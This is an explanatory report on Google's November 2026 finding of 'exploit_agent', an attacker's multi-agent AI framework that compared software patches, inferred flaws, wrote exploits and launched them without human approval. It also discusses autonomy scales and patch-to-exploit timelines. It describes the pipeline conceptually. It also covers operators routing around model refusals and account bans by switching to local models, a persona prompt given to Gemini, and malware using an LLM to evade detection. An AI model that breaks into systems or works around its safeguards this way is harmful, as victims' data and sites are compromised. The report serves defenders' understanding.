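# Google's November 2026 report of the first fully autonomous AI cyberattack

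## What Google reported and the terms needed to follow it

On 16 November 2026 Google reported that Russian-speaking attackers had used an AI system to find flaws in widely used software, write attacks on those flaws and launch them, with no person directing the steps. The finding came from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers, and Mandiant, a Google unit that investigates break-ins for clients. Researchers found the system, which they named exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet.

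When the maker of a popular web application released a fix, exploit_agent compared the code before and after, inferred which flaw the fix closed, then wrote and ran an attack on that flaw. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that victims' data on the same server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) points out that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into.

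Google reported the finding in the November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold" and written by Aurora Blum, Kelli Vanderlee, Jess Xia and David Mainor. The line "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived", which Newsweek and The Hill used in their headlines, comes from a shorter statement that Google issued with the report, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026). In that statement, Google also promoted its product Google AI Threat Defense. Both documents are dated Monday, November 16. Some outlets covered the news a day later, and Mancini's article in The Hill, *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (2026), dated the warning to Tuesday, November 17.

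The "threshold" in the title refers to a change since the previous edition. In September, GTIG wrote that it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Until then, it had mostly described people using AI to speed up work they still directed, such as composing deceptive emails or summarising stolen data. Skilled hackers often had to guide the earlier tools or fix their mistakes, according to a Politico passage in The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*.

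In November GTIG wrote that attackers had automated both the discovery of flaws and the attacks on them "without a human in the loop for the first time". Vanderlee put it a little more carefully in an interview for Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), calling it the first example "that we identified" of attackers using AI to automate finding a flaw, writing the attack and breaking in. Her description doesn't cover what an intruder does once inside.

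### The Threat Tracker and its evidence

GTIG publishes the AI Threat Tracker about once a quarter. In November 2025 Google reported the first malicious software that used an AI model while running to write or disguise parts of its own code. In February 2026 Google still described attackers as "beginning to show interest" in AI systems that act on their own. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 reported the first attack code that GTIG believed criminals had developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of September 2026 was subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy". On 30 October, Mandiant and GTIG published a separate guide for defenders, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), about attackers' use of ready-made AI attack tools.

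In the May edition GTIG named the three places its evidence comes from: Mandiant's investigations, Gemini and its own research.

Clients call in Mandiant after a break-in, so its investigators can read the logs and recover the tools that an intruder left behind. Google also runs Gemini, its family of AI models, and can examine how people misuse it. One group, which GTIG tracks as UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and used it to look for flaws in routers' built-in software. Google can close such users' accounts. GTIG's own research also covers material that attackers leave accessible elsewhere, including servers like the one that held exploit_agent.

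All three have gaps. When attackers use another company's model, or one that runs on their own machines, GTIG cannot read the conversation and has to judge from what the model produced. For example, the attack code it described in May contained long tutorial-style comments and a severity score that the model had made up. From these, GTIG concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped, though probably not Gemini. An attacker's server is better evidence than the style of the code because it gives investigators the tool itself, its settings and some of the stolen data. These show what the operator had built and that there were real victims, but they are weaker evidence of how each break-in went or how many attempts failed.

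### An ordinary break-in, step by step

Suppose a regional newspaper runs its website on popular publishing software. The software has a **vulnerability**, a flaw that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. For example, a form for readers' photographs might also accept a small program and let the sender run it.

To use the flaw, an attacker needs an **exploit**, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Someone who knows about a flaw may still lack a working exploit. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two vulnerabilities on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reported that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them.

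A working exploit gives the attacker initial control of the newspaper's web server. To keep that control, the attacker leaves a **webshell**, a small program that lets the intruder keep sending commands to the server. Repairing the original flaw does not remove the webshell, so the intruder can still have access after the newspaper updates its software. From the web server, the attacker explores the internal network (reconnaissance), guesses passwords and tries to reach machines that hold valuable data, such as the subscriber list. The attacker then copies the data to a **staging server**, a computer where attackers keep their tools and stolen data.

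A staging server led to the discovery of exploit_agent. The server held the AI system, the victims' data, and scripts for reconnaissance, guessing passwords and installing webshells. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells, which suggests that the operator expected other intruders to be inside the same sites already.

When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it writes a **patch**, an update that repairs it. A vulnerability that attackers use before the maker has a patch is a **zero-day**. One that is already disclosed or patched, but still open on systems that nobody has updated, is an **n-day**. A zero-day can later become an n-day. In late August attackers combined two zero-days in the print-management servers of PaperCut, an Australian company. Riley reported that within four days of disclosure, when the flaws had become n-days, the security company GreyNoise was tracking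 a campaign that exploited them and went on to hit hundreds of organisations.

Everyone can see a patch as soon as it is published, but it protects only those who have installed it, the computer scientist Craig Costello told Information Age. Anyone can learn what the patch repaired by comparing the software before and after the update, a technique called **patch diffing**. Defenders use it to judge how urgent an update is, while attackers use it to find the flaw and exploit it in systems whose owners have not updated. The **time to exploit** is the interval between the disclosure or patching of a vulnerability and its first use in an attack. If that interval shrinks to a day, a newspaper that installs its updates once a month is exposed for most of that month.

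None of this requires new attack methods. Matthews quotes John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, as saying that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

### From language model to multi-agent framework

A **large language model** (LLM) is an AI model that reads and writes text and code. On its own it produces only text. A hacker who asks one for an exploit has to copy the code, run it, read the error message and give that back to the model, so a person carries out every step between the model and the target. In the May edition, Google called an LLM used this way a "passive advisor".

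An **AI agent** is an LLM connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can act, see the result and choose its next step without a go-between. The surrounding software gives the model a goal, carries out each action the model chooses and feeds the result back to it. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time or money. PROMPTSPY, Android malware that GTIG examined in May, ran such a loop on a small scale. It sent Gemini a goal and a description of everything on the phone's screen. Gemini returned an action, such as a tap, and where on the screen to perform it, and the malware carried it out. This let PROMPTSPY pin itself in the phone's list of recent apps, which helped it stay on the device.

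Larger jobs suit a **multi-agent framework**, software that divides a task among several AI agents and passes results between them. One agent can search for weaknesses while another checks whether each suspected weakness is real. Many of these frameworks come from **penetration testing**, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The software also works without that permission. In May, GTIG reported that a suspected Chinese group had used Strix, a multi-agent framework for penetration testing, against targets that included a Japanese technology firm. The group used Strix to find vulnerabilities and confirm them automatically. It also used a second tool, Hexstrike, with a memory of earlier findings about the target, so that the agent could switch between scanning programs based on those findings.

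exploit_agent belongs to the same family. It chained several agents together and drew on several LLMs. Some were frontier models, the most capable that AI companies offer, which a customer's software reaches over the internet with an API key, a kind of password for programs. Others ran on local machines. A Russian comment in the configuration file told whoever set the system up where to enter the keys, so a person plainly had a part in it at the start.

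Google's claim is about what happened after that. A **human in the loop** is a person who must direct or approve steps while the system runs, and according to GTIG, exploit_agent needed nobody in that role to get from a patch to an attempted break-in. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, gives the example of an earlier breach of Mexican government systems in which a person did direct the AI. Claude Code, an AI agent from the company Anthropic, did skilled work in that breach, but the intruder assigned it the tasks of exploiting a vulnerability in a federal tax authority server and planting a webshell.

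### The other findings

exploit_agent took up only part of the November edition. GTIG's other main findings were these:

- A commercial contractor was building a platform, with help from Gemini, to run more than 100,000 social media accounts from racks of phones in the cloud, Riley reported.
- The operators of a separate influence platform, aimed at political opinion in Europe and the Middle East, asked AI models for photographs with deliberate camera flaws, so that the pictures would pass as smartphone shots.
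- State-backed groups used AI to create fake online identities, and GTIG's examples included the photographs on fake recruiter profiles of a suspected North Korean group.
- Hackers with links to North Korea were also working AI into the development of malicious software, according to Matthews.
- Criminals stole access to paid AI services and resold it, and some of the businesses whose cloud accounts they used faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day.
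- Attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026, against an average of eight a month in 2025, by the count that Otto cited.
- A group with links to China was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage.
- An intruder used CAIRN, an open-source multi-agent framework, during a break-in at an American aerospace organisation.
- Between late August and early October another attacker scanned a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities, with a customised platform built on PentAGI, which is also open source.
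- Agents that attack without restraint leave a conspicuous trail, and for now this makes them easier to detect.

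## How exploit_agent turned software patches into attacks

### What the staging server held

A staging server has to be reachable over the internet, so anyone who finds its address can look through the files unless the operator restricts access. Researchers have found other attackers' AI systems because the operators left their servers open. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes an open directory on a staging server that let researchers watch one such operation while it was in progress. The security company CloudSEK found a server that listed its operator's complete home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files and settings.

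On the server GTIG examined, exploit_agent was connected to both frontier and locally hosted LLMs. The company behind a frontier model can usually see the requests and close an account that breaks its rules, but no AI company sees requests to a locally hosted model.

The press accounts describe what sort of website the victims' data on the server pointed to, but not what the data was. Passwords, customer records and copies of web pages would each suggest a different motive.

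Information Age describes the scripts for reconnaissance, password guessing and webshells as tools for further crimes on systems already compromised. The operator erased rivals' webshells, probably to gain sole control, since a second intruder might damage the site or attract its owner's attention.

Scripts like these follow fixed instructions and need no AI. They start roughly where exploit_agent's reported work ended, after a successful attack on a web server. Otto, Riley and Information Age all list them separately from the framework, and none says that exploit_agent started the scripts. A person may have run them by hand.

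### Patch diffing

A hypothetical public library website illustrates how much patch diffing can reveal. Members can look up their loans on the site, and every loan record has a number. The old version of the software shows whichever record has the requested number. The new version first checks that the record belongs to the member who has signed in.

Someone who compares the two versions sees one added check and can conclude that the old version lacked it, even if the software's maker described the update as "minor fixes". On any library site that still runs the old version, a member can read what someone else has borrowed by asking for that person's record number.

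The comparison shows where the flaw was and roughly what was wrong, but it doesn't produce an attack. The person reading it still has to find out whether record numbers are easy to guess, whether a visitor needs an account, and whether another part of the site blocks the request first.

Patch diffing has traditionally required a skilled researcher, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponizes Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Reports*, an IT company's summary of SecurityWeek coverage. This is partly because many makers distribute their programs as machine code, which a researcher has to translate back into readable code. Web applications are often easier. WordPress, the publishing software behind a large share of the world's websites, and its plugins are distributed largely as readable PHP code. Inside IT's *KI-Agent entwickelt Exploits erstmals voll automatisch*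 (2026) reports that exploit_agent compared source code, the form programmers write, so its models could read both versions directly.

Riley reports that GTIG believes attackers may find it more efficient to use LLMs on n-days than to hunt for zero-days, because the source material for a patched flaw is finite. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) says this material includes the code changes, release notes and public research. An attacker with a security patch knows that a flaw existed and that the repair is among the changed lines, whereas someone hunting for a zero-day may read an entire program and find nothing.

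Google uses the phrase "vulnerability discovery", but in the process that the press accounts describe, exploit_agent identified flaws that the software's makers had already found and repaired. The accounts give no example of it finding a flaw that the maker did not know about.

### From a new patch to a suspected flaw

The accounts agree on the order of the steps, from watching for patches to running an exploit. They don't report where the process failed, so most of the weak points described here are inferences from other cases and from how web software works.

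To watch for patches, a system needs a list of applications and the places where their makers publish updates. For each patch, it produces two versions of the application, one from before the patch and one from after. GTIG found that exploit_agent did this continuously for popular web applications. Popularity matters because an attacker can reuse one exploit on every site that has not updated. In July 2026, *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* (Constantin, 2026) reported mass attacks on two flaws that WordPress had already patched. Millions of sites may have been exposed, and AI had helped with both discovery and exploitation.

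Watching for patches doesn't work when a company can fix a flaw without releasing any code, as it can with a webmail service that runs on its own computers. Many websites also install updates automatically, so the flaw may be gone from them before an attacker has finished reading the patch.

The comparison produces a list of the lines that changed between the two versions. Programmers have had software that does this without AI since the 1970s. It rarely makes mistakes, but the list can be far too long, because an update may contain new features, translations and tidied code along with the security fix. Only three of several thousand changed lines may matter. The maker may also have repaired the flaw in a component that the whole application shares, rather than in the code for the page that an attacker would visit.

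The next step is to work out which change closed a flaw, and an LLM is most useful here. It reads the changed lines, the code around them and perhaps the release notes, then describes which part of the application the suspected flaw affects, what was wrong and who could have exploited it. An ordinary comparison program can report that a line is new, but it can't explain that the line stops one library member from accessing another's records.

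The AI-assisted exploit that GTIG reported in May used a flaw of this type. According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), a developer had hard-coded an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted the program's own login rules. Each line of such code can look correct, so finding the mistake requires understanding what the program is supposed to enforce. LLMs can often work that out from the surrounding code.

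Faisal reports that exploit_agent was doing similar work. He writes that an excerpt Google published shows the framework examining the access controls of Spectra, a WordPress plugin. Access controls are the rules about who may see or change what, like the ownership check on the library's website. No other press account cited here mentions Spectra, and Faisal doesn't say whether exploit_agent found a flaw in it or used it to attack anyone.

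A model can misread the code at this stage. It may pick a harmless change, or notice a missing check but overlook a second check elsewhere that still protects the data. It may also find a real flaw that is of little use to attackers. The flaw in the May case, for example, let attackers skip the second step of a login only if they already had a valid username and password. That exploit also included a made-up severity score, which would have misled anyone who relied on the model's assessment.

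### From a suspected flaw to an attack

To draft an exploit, a model starts from the description of the flaw and writes a program meant to take advantage of it. The exploit may not work, as with most of the hundreds that appeared after the PHP patches in October. The model may also refuse to write one. *Automation-Exploit* (Andreucci and Castiglione, 2026), a paper on a multi-agent framework for penetration testing, lists models' safety filters among the obstacles that LLM agents face in this work.

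Inside IT writes that exploit_agent produced a working exploit, and Information Age also describes the exploits as working. Matthews reports Google's caveat that some AI-generated exploits failed, but the caveat was about autonomous hacking tools in general. These accounts are compatible, since some of exploit_agent's drafts could have worked and others failed. None of the three gives a proportion.

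Attackers can raise that proportion by testing each draft and correcting it. The security research group Talos describes a Chinese-speaking attacker, UAT-10147, who used AI to refine exploits over several rounds and check that they worked. Vanderlee told Information Age that agents now "troubleshoot errors" and try several routes into a system, but she was talking about agents in general. The accounts of exploit_agent mention no test between drafting an exploit and running it, so each exploit may have been tested for the first time on a victim's website.

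To run the exploit, an attacker needs the addresses of sites that still use the old version. Information Age reports that exploit_agent could start running the exploit without asking for approval. The press accounts do not make clear how the system chose its targets. In the UAT-10147 case, Talos found a text file with about 170,000 web addresses, but nobody has reported a similar list from the exploit_agent server.

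An exploit that is correct in principle can still fail here. The owner may have just installed the patch, a firewall may block the request, or the site may use unusual settings. Andreucci and Castiglione also warn that attacking live systems is risky. Exploiting some flaws involves corrupting a program's memory, which can crash the target. They propose reducing this risk with a digital twin, a copy of the target on which the software can try an attack first. A flaw like the one on the library's website is less likely to cause a crash, because the attacker only requests a record and the site sends it.

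Human mistakes can also disrupt an attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals in the May case had a working exploit and planned to use it on a mass scale, but errors in their implementation probably interfered with that plan.

Errors accumulate from one stage to the next. If a hypothetical system identified the right flaw in 80% of patches, wrote a working exploit for 80% of those flaws, and ran 80% of those exploits successfully, about half of all patches would lead to a successful attack (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). A much lower rate could still satisfy an attacker, because a failed attempt uses little more than computing time, while a successful exploit also works on other sites that have not updated. In a passage quoted by Otto, GTIG listed the "ease of integrating new exploits" among its reasons for expecting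 more attackers to use such frameworks.

### Why several agents and models may have shared the work

Neither Otto nor Riley says which of exploit_agent's agents or models did which part of the work, so any explanation of the design is inference.

One likely reason for dividing the work among agents is that models tend to become less reliable as their input grows, and a large update can change thousands of lines. If one agent sorts the changes and passes on only the suspicious ones, the next can focus on a few dozen lines and the code around them. A separate agent can also check the result. A model often sticks to an explanation it has just proposed, whereas an agent assigned only to look for errors may reject it.

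Cost could explain the mix of models. exploit_agent compared code continuously, and most application updates contain nothing an attacker can use. AI companies charge for frontier models by the amount of text the models process, so it would make sense to use a cheaper local model to discard routine updates and save the frontier models for difficult code. An operator can also fall back on local models when a frontier model refuses a request or its developer closes the account.

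The design may have been less deliberate than this. Information Age writes that the framework "allowed" hackers to integrate several local and external models, which could mean that the models were used together or only that the operator could choose among them. If the operator only had a choice of models, a single one may have done nearly all the work.

### What Google has not published

Google did not disclose how many organisations were broken into. Otto, Riley, Matthews, Information Age and Inside IT do not name the models or any vulnerability that exploit_agent used in a successful attack, and they give no success rate or dates of operation.

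Without the names of the models, outsiders cannot tell whose safeguards failed, or whether the local models were good enough to do the job alone. Inside IT reports that Google disabled accounts and projects that had misused its AI services, but does not connect this with exploit_agent. The names of the vulnerabilities would let website owners search their records for signs of an attack. They would also let other researchers judge how hard the work was, since a missing ownership check is much easier to exploit than a flaw that depends on several unusual conditions at once.

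The dates are uncertain by more than a few weeks. The change between GTIG's September and November editions narrows down only when GTIG recognised what it was looking at, and the operator could have started earlier.

Google may have good reasons for withholding some of this, such as protecting victims or continuing an investigation, but other researchers have published more about comparable cases. Talos named Brazil, Bolivia, China, Canada and Vietnam as countries with affected servers in the UAT-10147 case. Hunt.io and Diachenko named the Thai ministry in their title after notifying Thailand's cybersecurity authorities and waiting seven days.

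The most important unanswered question is whether exploit_agent was used to steal the data stored on the same server. The operator had other ways to get it. Someone could have broken into a site with a guessed password, installed a webshell and copied the files without using the AI system.

Vanderlee's statement to Information Age is the best evidence that the automated exploits worked, but it is ambiguous. She said the attacker had used LLMs to automate exploitation "to gain unauthorised access to organisations", which can mean either that the attacker got in or that getting in was the purpose. As a co-author of Google's report, she presumably knows more about the evidence than GTIG published. Two other descriptions are more cautious. Craig Costello, the computer scientist who spoke to the same outlet, called the end point an "attempted break-in", and Matthews writes that the software "could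 then attempt" to exploit the weaknesses.

Files left on a server can sometimes settle such a question. CloudSEK's analysts worked only from a saved copy of the server they had found, without running the attacker's code or connecting to the attacker's or the victims' machines. Even so, they could trace the operation from the instructions the operator sent to a group of AI agents over the messaging service Telegram to the stolen passwords and cryptocurrency keys that came back. The equivalent evidence for exploit_agent would be a log of an automated attack on a particular website, followed by the arrival of that website's data on the server. None of the press accounts mentions such evidence.

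## How much of the attack ran without a person

According to Google, exploit_agent needed no human help between the release of a patch and an attempt to exploit the flaw that the patch fixed. People had to set up the system, and a person probably chose the websites it attacked. Who or what stole the data afterwards is unknown.

GTIG's claim covers only the middle of that sequence. In a sentence Otto quotes, GTIG writes that attackers used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". That doesn't cover anything an intruder does after the exploit works. Otto's own summary goes further and describes an attack "without a human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion". In the passage Mancini quotes from Google's shorter statement, attackers' systems scan updates, work out which flaw a patch repaired and build an attack, "all without human involvement". The passage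 doesn't mention launching the attack, although GTIG includes that step in the full report.

### The division of labour

Some of the tasks in the exploit_agent case are documented, while others have to be inferred from what was on the server.

| Task | Who or what did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Building the framework | One or more people, perhaps with AI help | Inferred |
| Entering the keys for the AI models | A person | Inferred from a documented instruction in the configuration file |
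| Setting up the server and the local models | A person | Inferred |
| Choosing which applications to watch | Probably a person | Inferred |
| Choosing which websites to attack | Probably a person | Inferred from the pattern of victims |
| Comparing code before and after each patch | exploit_agent | Documented |
| Identifying the flaw and drafting an exploit | exploit_agent | Documented |
| Launching the exploit | exploit_agent | Documented as an automatic step, but without a public record of any particular attack |
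| Exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells | Scripts, started by a person or by other software | Scripts documented, use inferred |
| Copying victims' data to the server | Unknown | Data documented, method unknown |
| Selling or otherwise using the data | A person, if anyone did | Inferred |

The clearest trace of a person is the Russian comment in the configuration file. Riley quotes it as an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat", and Otto adds that the keys were for "auto-exploitation". Whoever entered them would have known the system was meant to attack by itself.

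The mention of a chat is harder to interpret. exploit_agent may have had a chat window for the operator's instructions, which would have let a person step in during an attack even if the system didn't require it. Or the author may have had an AI assistant write the configuration file, and the assistant added a reminder not to paste keys into their conversation.

There is no direct evidence of who chose exploit_agent's targets, and this gap matters more than most of the others. Matthews and Information Age both attribute the interest in French media, entertainment and education to the operator. That seems likely, since a system told only to attack unpatched software would be unlikely to concentrate on one country. The operator could have chosen the targets simply by supplying a list of websites, leaving the software to determine how to attack them.

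But the same pattern could arise without such a decision. If one of the exploits worked on a plugin used mainly by French publishers, most of the victims would be French even if the system had searched the whole internet.

The operator's work probably didn't end with the setup either. Someone who kept exploit_agent running for weeks would have had to pay for servers, restart the software when it crashed, and replace keys when AI companies closed accounts for breaking their rules. None of the reported evidence suggests that the system could do these things itself.

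### What "no human in the loop" means

People who write about automated weapons often distinguish between a person in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. Suppose exploit_agent has an exploit ready for a school's website. With a person in the loop, it waits for the operator to approve the attack. With a person on the loop, it attacks without waiting, but the operator is watching and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, nobody is watching, or the attack is over before anyone can react.

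No person had to approve exploit_agent's attacks, but it is unknown whether the operator was supervising them. GTIG's claim would be true whether the operator checked the results every hour or left the system alone for a week.

Other descriptions of the case claim less autonomy than GTIG's does. Craig Costello, a computer scientist, told Information Age that the system was set up to work "without a person steering each step". That would also fit a system whose operator occasionally corrected it, or one that asked for permission before the final attack. Matthews writes of attacks with "little or no human intervention", which also allows for some intervention.

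GTIG's analysts examined the server, so their wording should count for more than an outsider's paraphrase. But the published details mainly describe how the system was designed to run. The operator could still have intervened often, for example to discard a bad exploit or restart a stalled attack.

### Unattended and autonomous

Software can run unattended without being autonomous in any meaningful sense. Hackers use scripts that try one known exploit on thousands of websites overnight. In its September report, quoted by Gizmodo, GTIG called "traditional script-based automation" a long-standing staple. Nobody approves each attempt, but a person has already found the flaw, written the exploit and decided what the script will do. If a website differs from what that person expected, the script fails.

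exploit_agent left more of the decisions to software. For each patch, its models had to judge which change closed a flaw and then write new code to exploit it. The operator could not have written those instructions in advance, because the patch did not yet exist.

The system's freedom still seems to have been limited. In the press accounts, it always watches, compares, drafts and attacks in that order, and whoever set it up chose the goal. In its statement, Google asks readers to "imagine a hacker that doesn't eat, sleep, or get tired", but a human hacker also decides what is worth stealing, finds another way in when the first is blocked and obtains equipment.

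Google had also called attacks autonomous before it found exploit_agent. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a special report from March, describes a move in 2025 from "human-in-the-loop use" to "highly autonomous and adaptive attacks". At the start of that year, state-backed hackers were mostly using AI for translation, research and fragments of code, and GTIG saw no new offensive capabilities. In June 2025 GTIG identified PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that used Gemini to rewrite its code every hour so that security software would not recognise it. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used another program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine, which used an LLM to generate the commands for stealing documents.

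PROMPTFLUX needed no human approval for its hourly requests to have its code rewritten. But rewriting code to avoid detection is a small part of an attack, and Mandiant does not describe PROMPTFLUX as finding vulnerabilities or writing exploits for them. The phrase "no human in the loop" is therefore informative only if it is clear which tasks it covers.

Google's descriptions of attacks in September and October 2026 gave people a larger role. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, summarised the September findings as attacks "with less human direction". In its October guide for defenders, Google wrote of "highly-automated intrusions". In November, GTIG reported a case in which software moved from searching for a flaw to writing an exploit to carrying out the attack, with no person needed to pass the work from one step to the next.

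### Google's "Stage 5"

According to Mancini, Google's analysts also said the threat had reached "Stage 5", at which AI models carry out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" and at least one human operator is involved. The attack lifecycle runs from the first reconnaissance to the theft of data. The involvement of a human operator appears to contradict the phrase "all without human involvement", which Mancini quotes from Google in the same article.

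The two descriptions are compatible, because someone can be involved in an attack without being in the loop while it runs. The person who entered the keys had nothing to approve between the patch and the attack. exploit_agent also did work from more than one stage of an attack, so it fits Mancini's wording of Stage 5.

The descriptions may also refer to different cases. Mancini applies Stage 5 to the overall threat level, and other attackers in the November edition used AI for less of the work. Riley reports that they automated "discrete steps of live intrusions" with open-source frameworks, which probably left people to connect those steps. The Stage 5 wording also resembles GTIG's statement in its September report, quoted by Gizmodo, that attackers had begun to use AI in "multiple stages of an attack lifecycle". GTIG had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target at that point,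 so it may have had human-directed attacks in mind when it defined Stage 5.

The article's exact wording can't settle how much of the attack ran without a person, because Mancini quotes only the phrase about lifecycle stages and paraphrases the part about the operator. If Google's definition limited the operator to a particular role, such as supervision, the paraphrase omits that. Mancini also doesn't define the other stages or name the Google publication where the scale first appeared, so his article doesn't show how Stage 5 differs from Stage 4 or whether Stage 5 is the highest.

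Mancini's wording of Stage 5 is also too broad to capture what was new about exploit_agent. It would cover the earlier breach of Mexican government systems with Claude Code, even though the intruder there assigned the AI its tasks, which exploit_agent's operator apparently didn't have to do.

### How other scales would classify the case

Two scales from outside cybersecurity separate these cases better, because they define each level by what is left for a person to do.

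In 2025 the researchers Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five levels of autonomy for AI agents, named after the user's role. From lowest to highest, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. The agent consults an approver only at certain points, such as before a risky action, while an observer can only watch the agent or stop it. exploit_agent could attack without approval, so its user would be an observer, the highest level. In the Mexican case, the intruder assigned tasks to the AI, which would put that system at a lower level.

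Even at the highest level of autonomy on this scale, the agent has a human user. But if exploit_agent's operator regularly answered its questions in a chat, they would be closer to a consultant, and the system would drop two levels.

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an older, ten-level scale in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 5 the computer carries out an action if a person approves it, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without waiting, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports to the person afterwards. exploit_agent's launch of an exploit would be at level 7 or above. Placing it more exactly would require knowing what the system reported to its operator, and Google has not published that.

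A scale like this works best for one task at a time. If the operator typed in the list of French websites, the choice of targets would be at level 1, where the person does everything, even though the launch was at level 7 or higher. Averaging the two levels would hide that a person made one decision and software made the other.

MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, ATT&CK, classifies what an attacker did, such as exploiting a flaw in a public website, so an attack that exploit_agent launched would have the same entry as one that a person typed. Anthropic found this to be a problem when it compared misuse of its models with the catalogue. All 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity matched existing categories, but ATT&CK had no identifiers for the behaviour that set the most dangerous attackers apart, including "AI-directed execution with no human intervention".

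The amount of human work per attack may be more useful to defenders than any of these levels. National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* says attackers' current advantage is efficiency, because work that used to need repeated research and coding now takes "less operator time". Suppose one attacker spends ten minutes approving each of 20 attacks on different organisations, about three hours in total, and another spends a week preparing a single attack that then runs unattended. Only the second attacker's attack runs without a person, but it takes far more human work per attack.

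## How quickly a patch now becomes an exploit

On 31 August 2026 an attacker used AI to compare a print-management program before and after its patch, and broke into a first victim's server just under four hours after starting work. The patch had been out for four days by then, which gave customers time to install it. A system that watches for patches continuously, as exploit_agent did, could cut that time to little more than the few hours the attack takes.

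### Why a known flaw is easier to exploit

A patch limits the search for the flaw to the changed lines. It usually comes with a public advisory, which narrows the search further because it often names the faulty component, the type of mistake and what an attacker could gain.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Richard Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such a description helps. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when it was given the public description of each, at about $8.80 per successful exploit. Without the descriptions, it exploited 7%. Newer models are far more capable, so the gap between the two results is more informative today than either success rate.

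Saad Ullah and colleagues ran a larger test in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025). Their multi-agent framework started from the public record of a vulnerability, rebuilt the vulnerable program, wrote an exploit and checked it. It reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77.

Success rates like these depend on how strictly someone checks the exploits. SecHub's *Hacking using AI-written exploits* describes a 2026 academic test in which researchers reviewed the results by hand and found 71.5% of the supposedly successful exploits were invalid. Some printed a success message without contacting the target.

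A patch helps with this problem too, because it gives the attacker two versions to test against. A real exploit works on the old version and fails on the new one, while a fake that only prints "success" does so on both. An attacker looking for a zero-day has no patched version, so they can't make this comparison.

Researchers automated part of this work long before LLMs. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues used Microsoft's patches for five of its programs to generate exploits. Their method looked for a new check on the program's input and calculated an input that would fail it. The patched program would reject that input, but the old one would accept it and might malfunction. This works best when the patch adds a check that a computer can express as a mathematical condition. An LLM can also handle flaws in a program's logic, like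 the missing check on the library's website.

Some software makers withhold details because they know their explanations help attackers. *Behind the scenes* (2026), by the chief executive of the print-software company PaperCut, explains that the company gave few details in its first notices because even minor technical clues can "narrow the search space" for someone trying to recreate an exploit. But PaperCut could not withhold the patch, and the attacker of 31 August compared it with the old version.

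### Why attackers may prefer n-days

The argument by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) that LLMs favour n-days over zero-days goes back to its statistical study of 30 September, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), where it is worded tentatively. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) quotes GTIG as writing that "it is possible" attackers find it easier or more efficient to have AI tools analyse patches, advisories and sample exploits than to discover new flaws.

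Most of the growth in exploited vulnerabilities that the study counted came from n-days, which fits the argument. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that attackers exploited an average of 18 vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose from eight to 11 a month, so n-days rose from 2.5 to about seven.

The counts don't show whether AI caused the growth, because they record which vulnerabilities attackers used, not how they wrote the exploits. Attackers also had more patches to choose from, as disclosures of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. That could explain part of the increase even if attackers' preferences stayed the same.

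AI also adds to the supply of n-days. Hacktron AI, a research agent looking for flaws on behalf of defenders, found a vulnerability in BeyondTrust's remote-access software on its own. The disclosure in February also gave attackers something to work from. Greig reports that GTIG saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of the disclosure and five more within seven.

Flaws that AI finds also tend to be more useful to attackers. Half of the vulnerabilities that GTIG identified as likely AI discoveries allowed remote code execution (running programs on the target from a distance), compared with 26% of other vulnerabilities. Mascellino reports Google's explanation that researchers tend to point their agents at critical systems, so the difference may depend more on where the agents look than on what they are good at finding.

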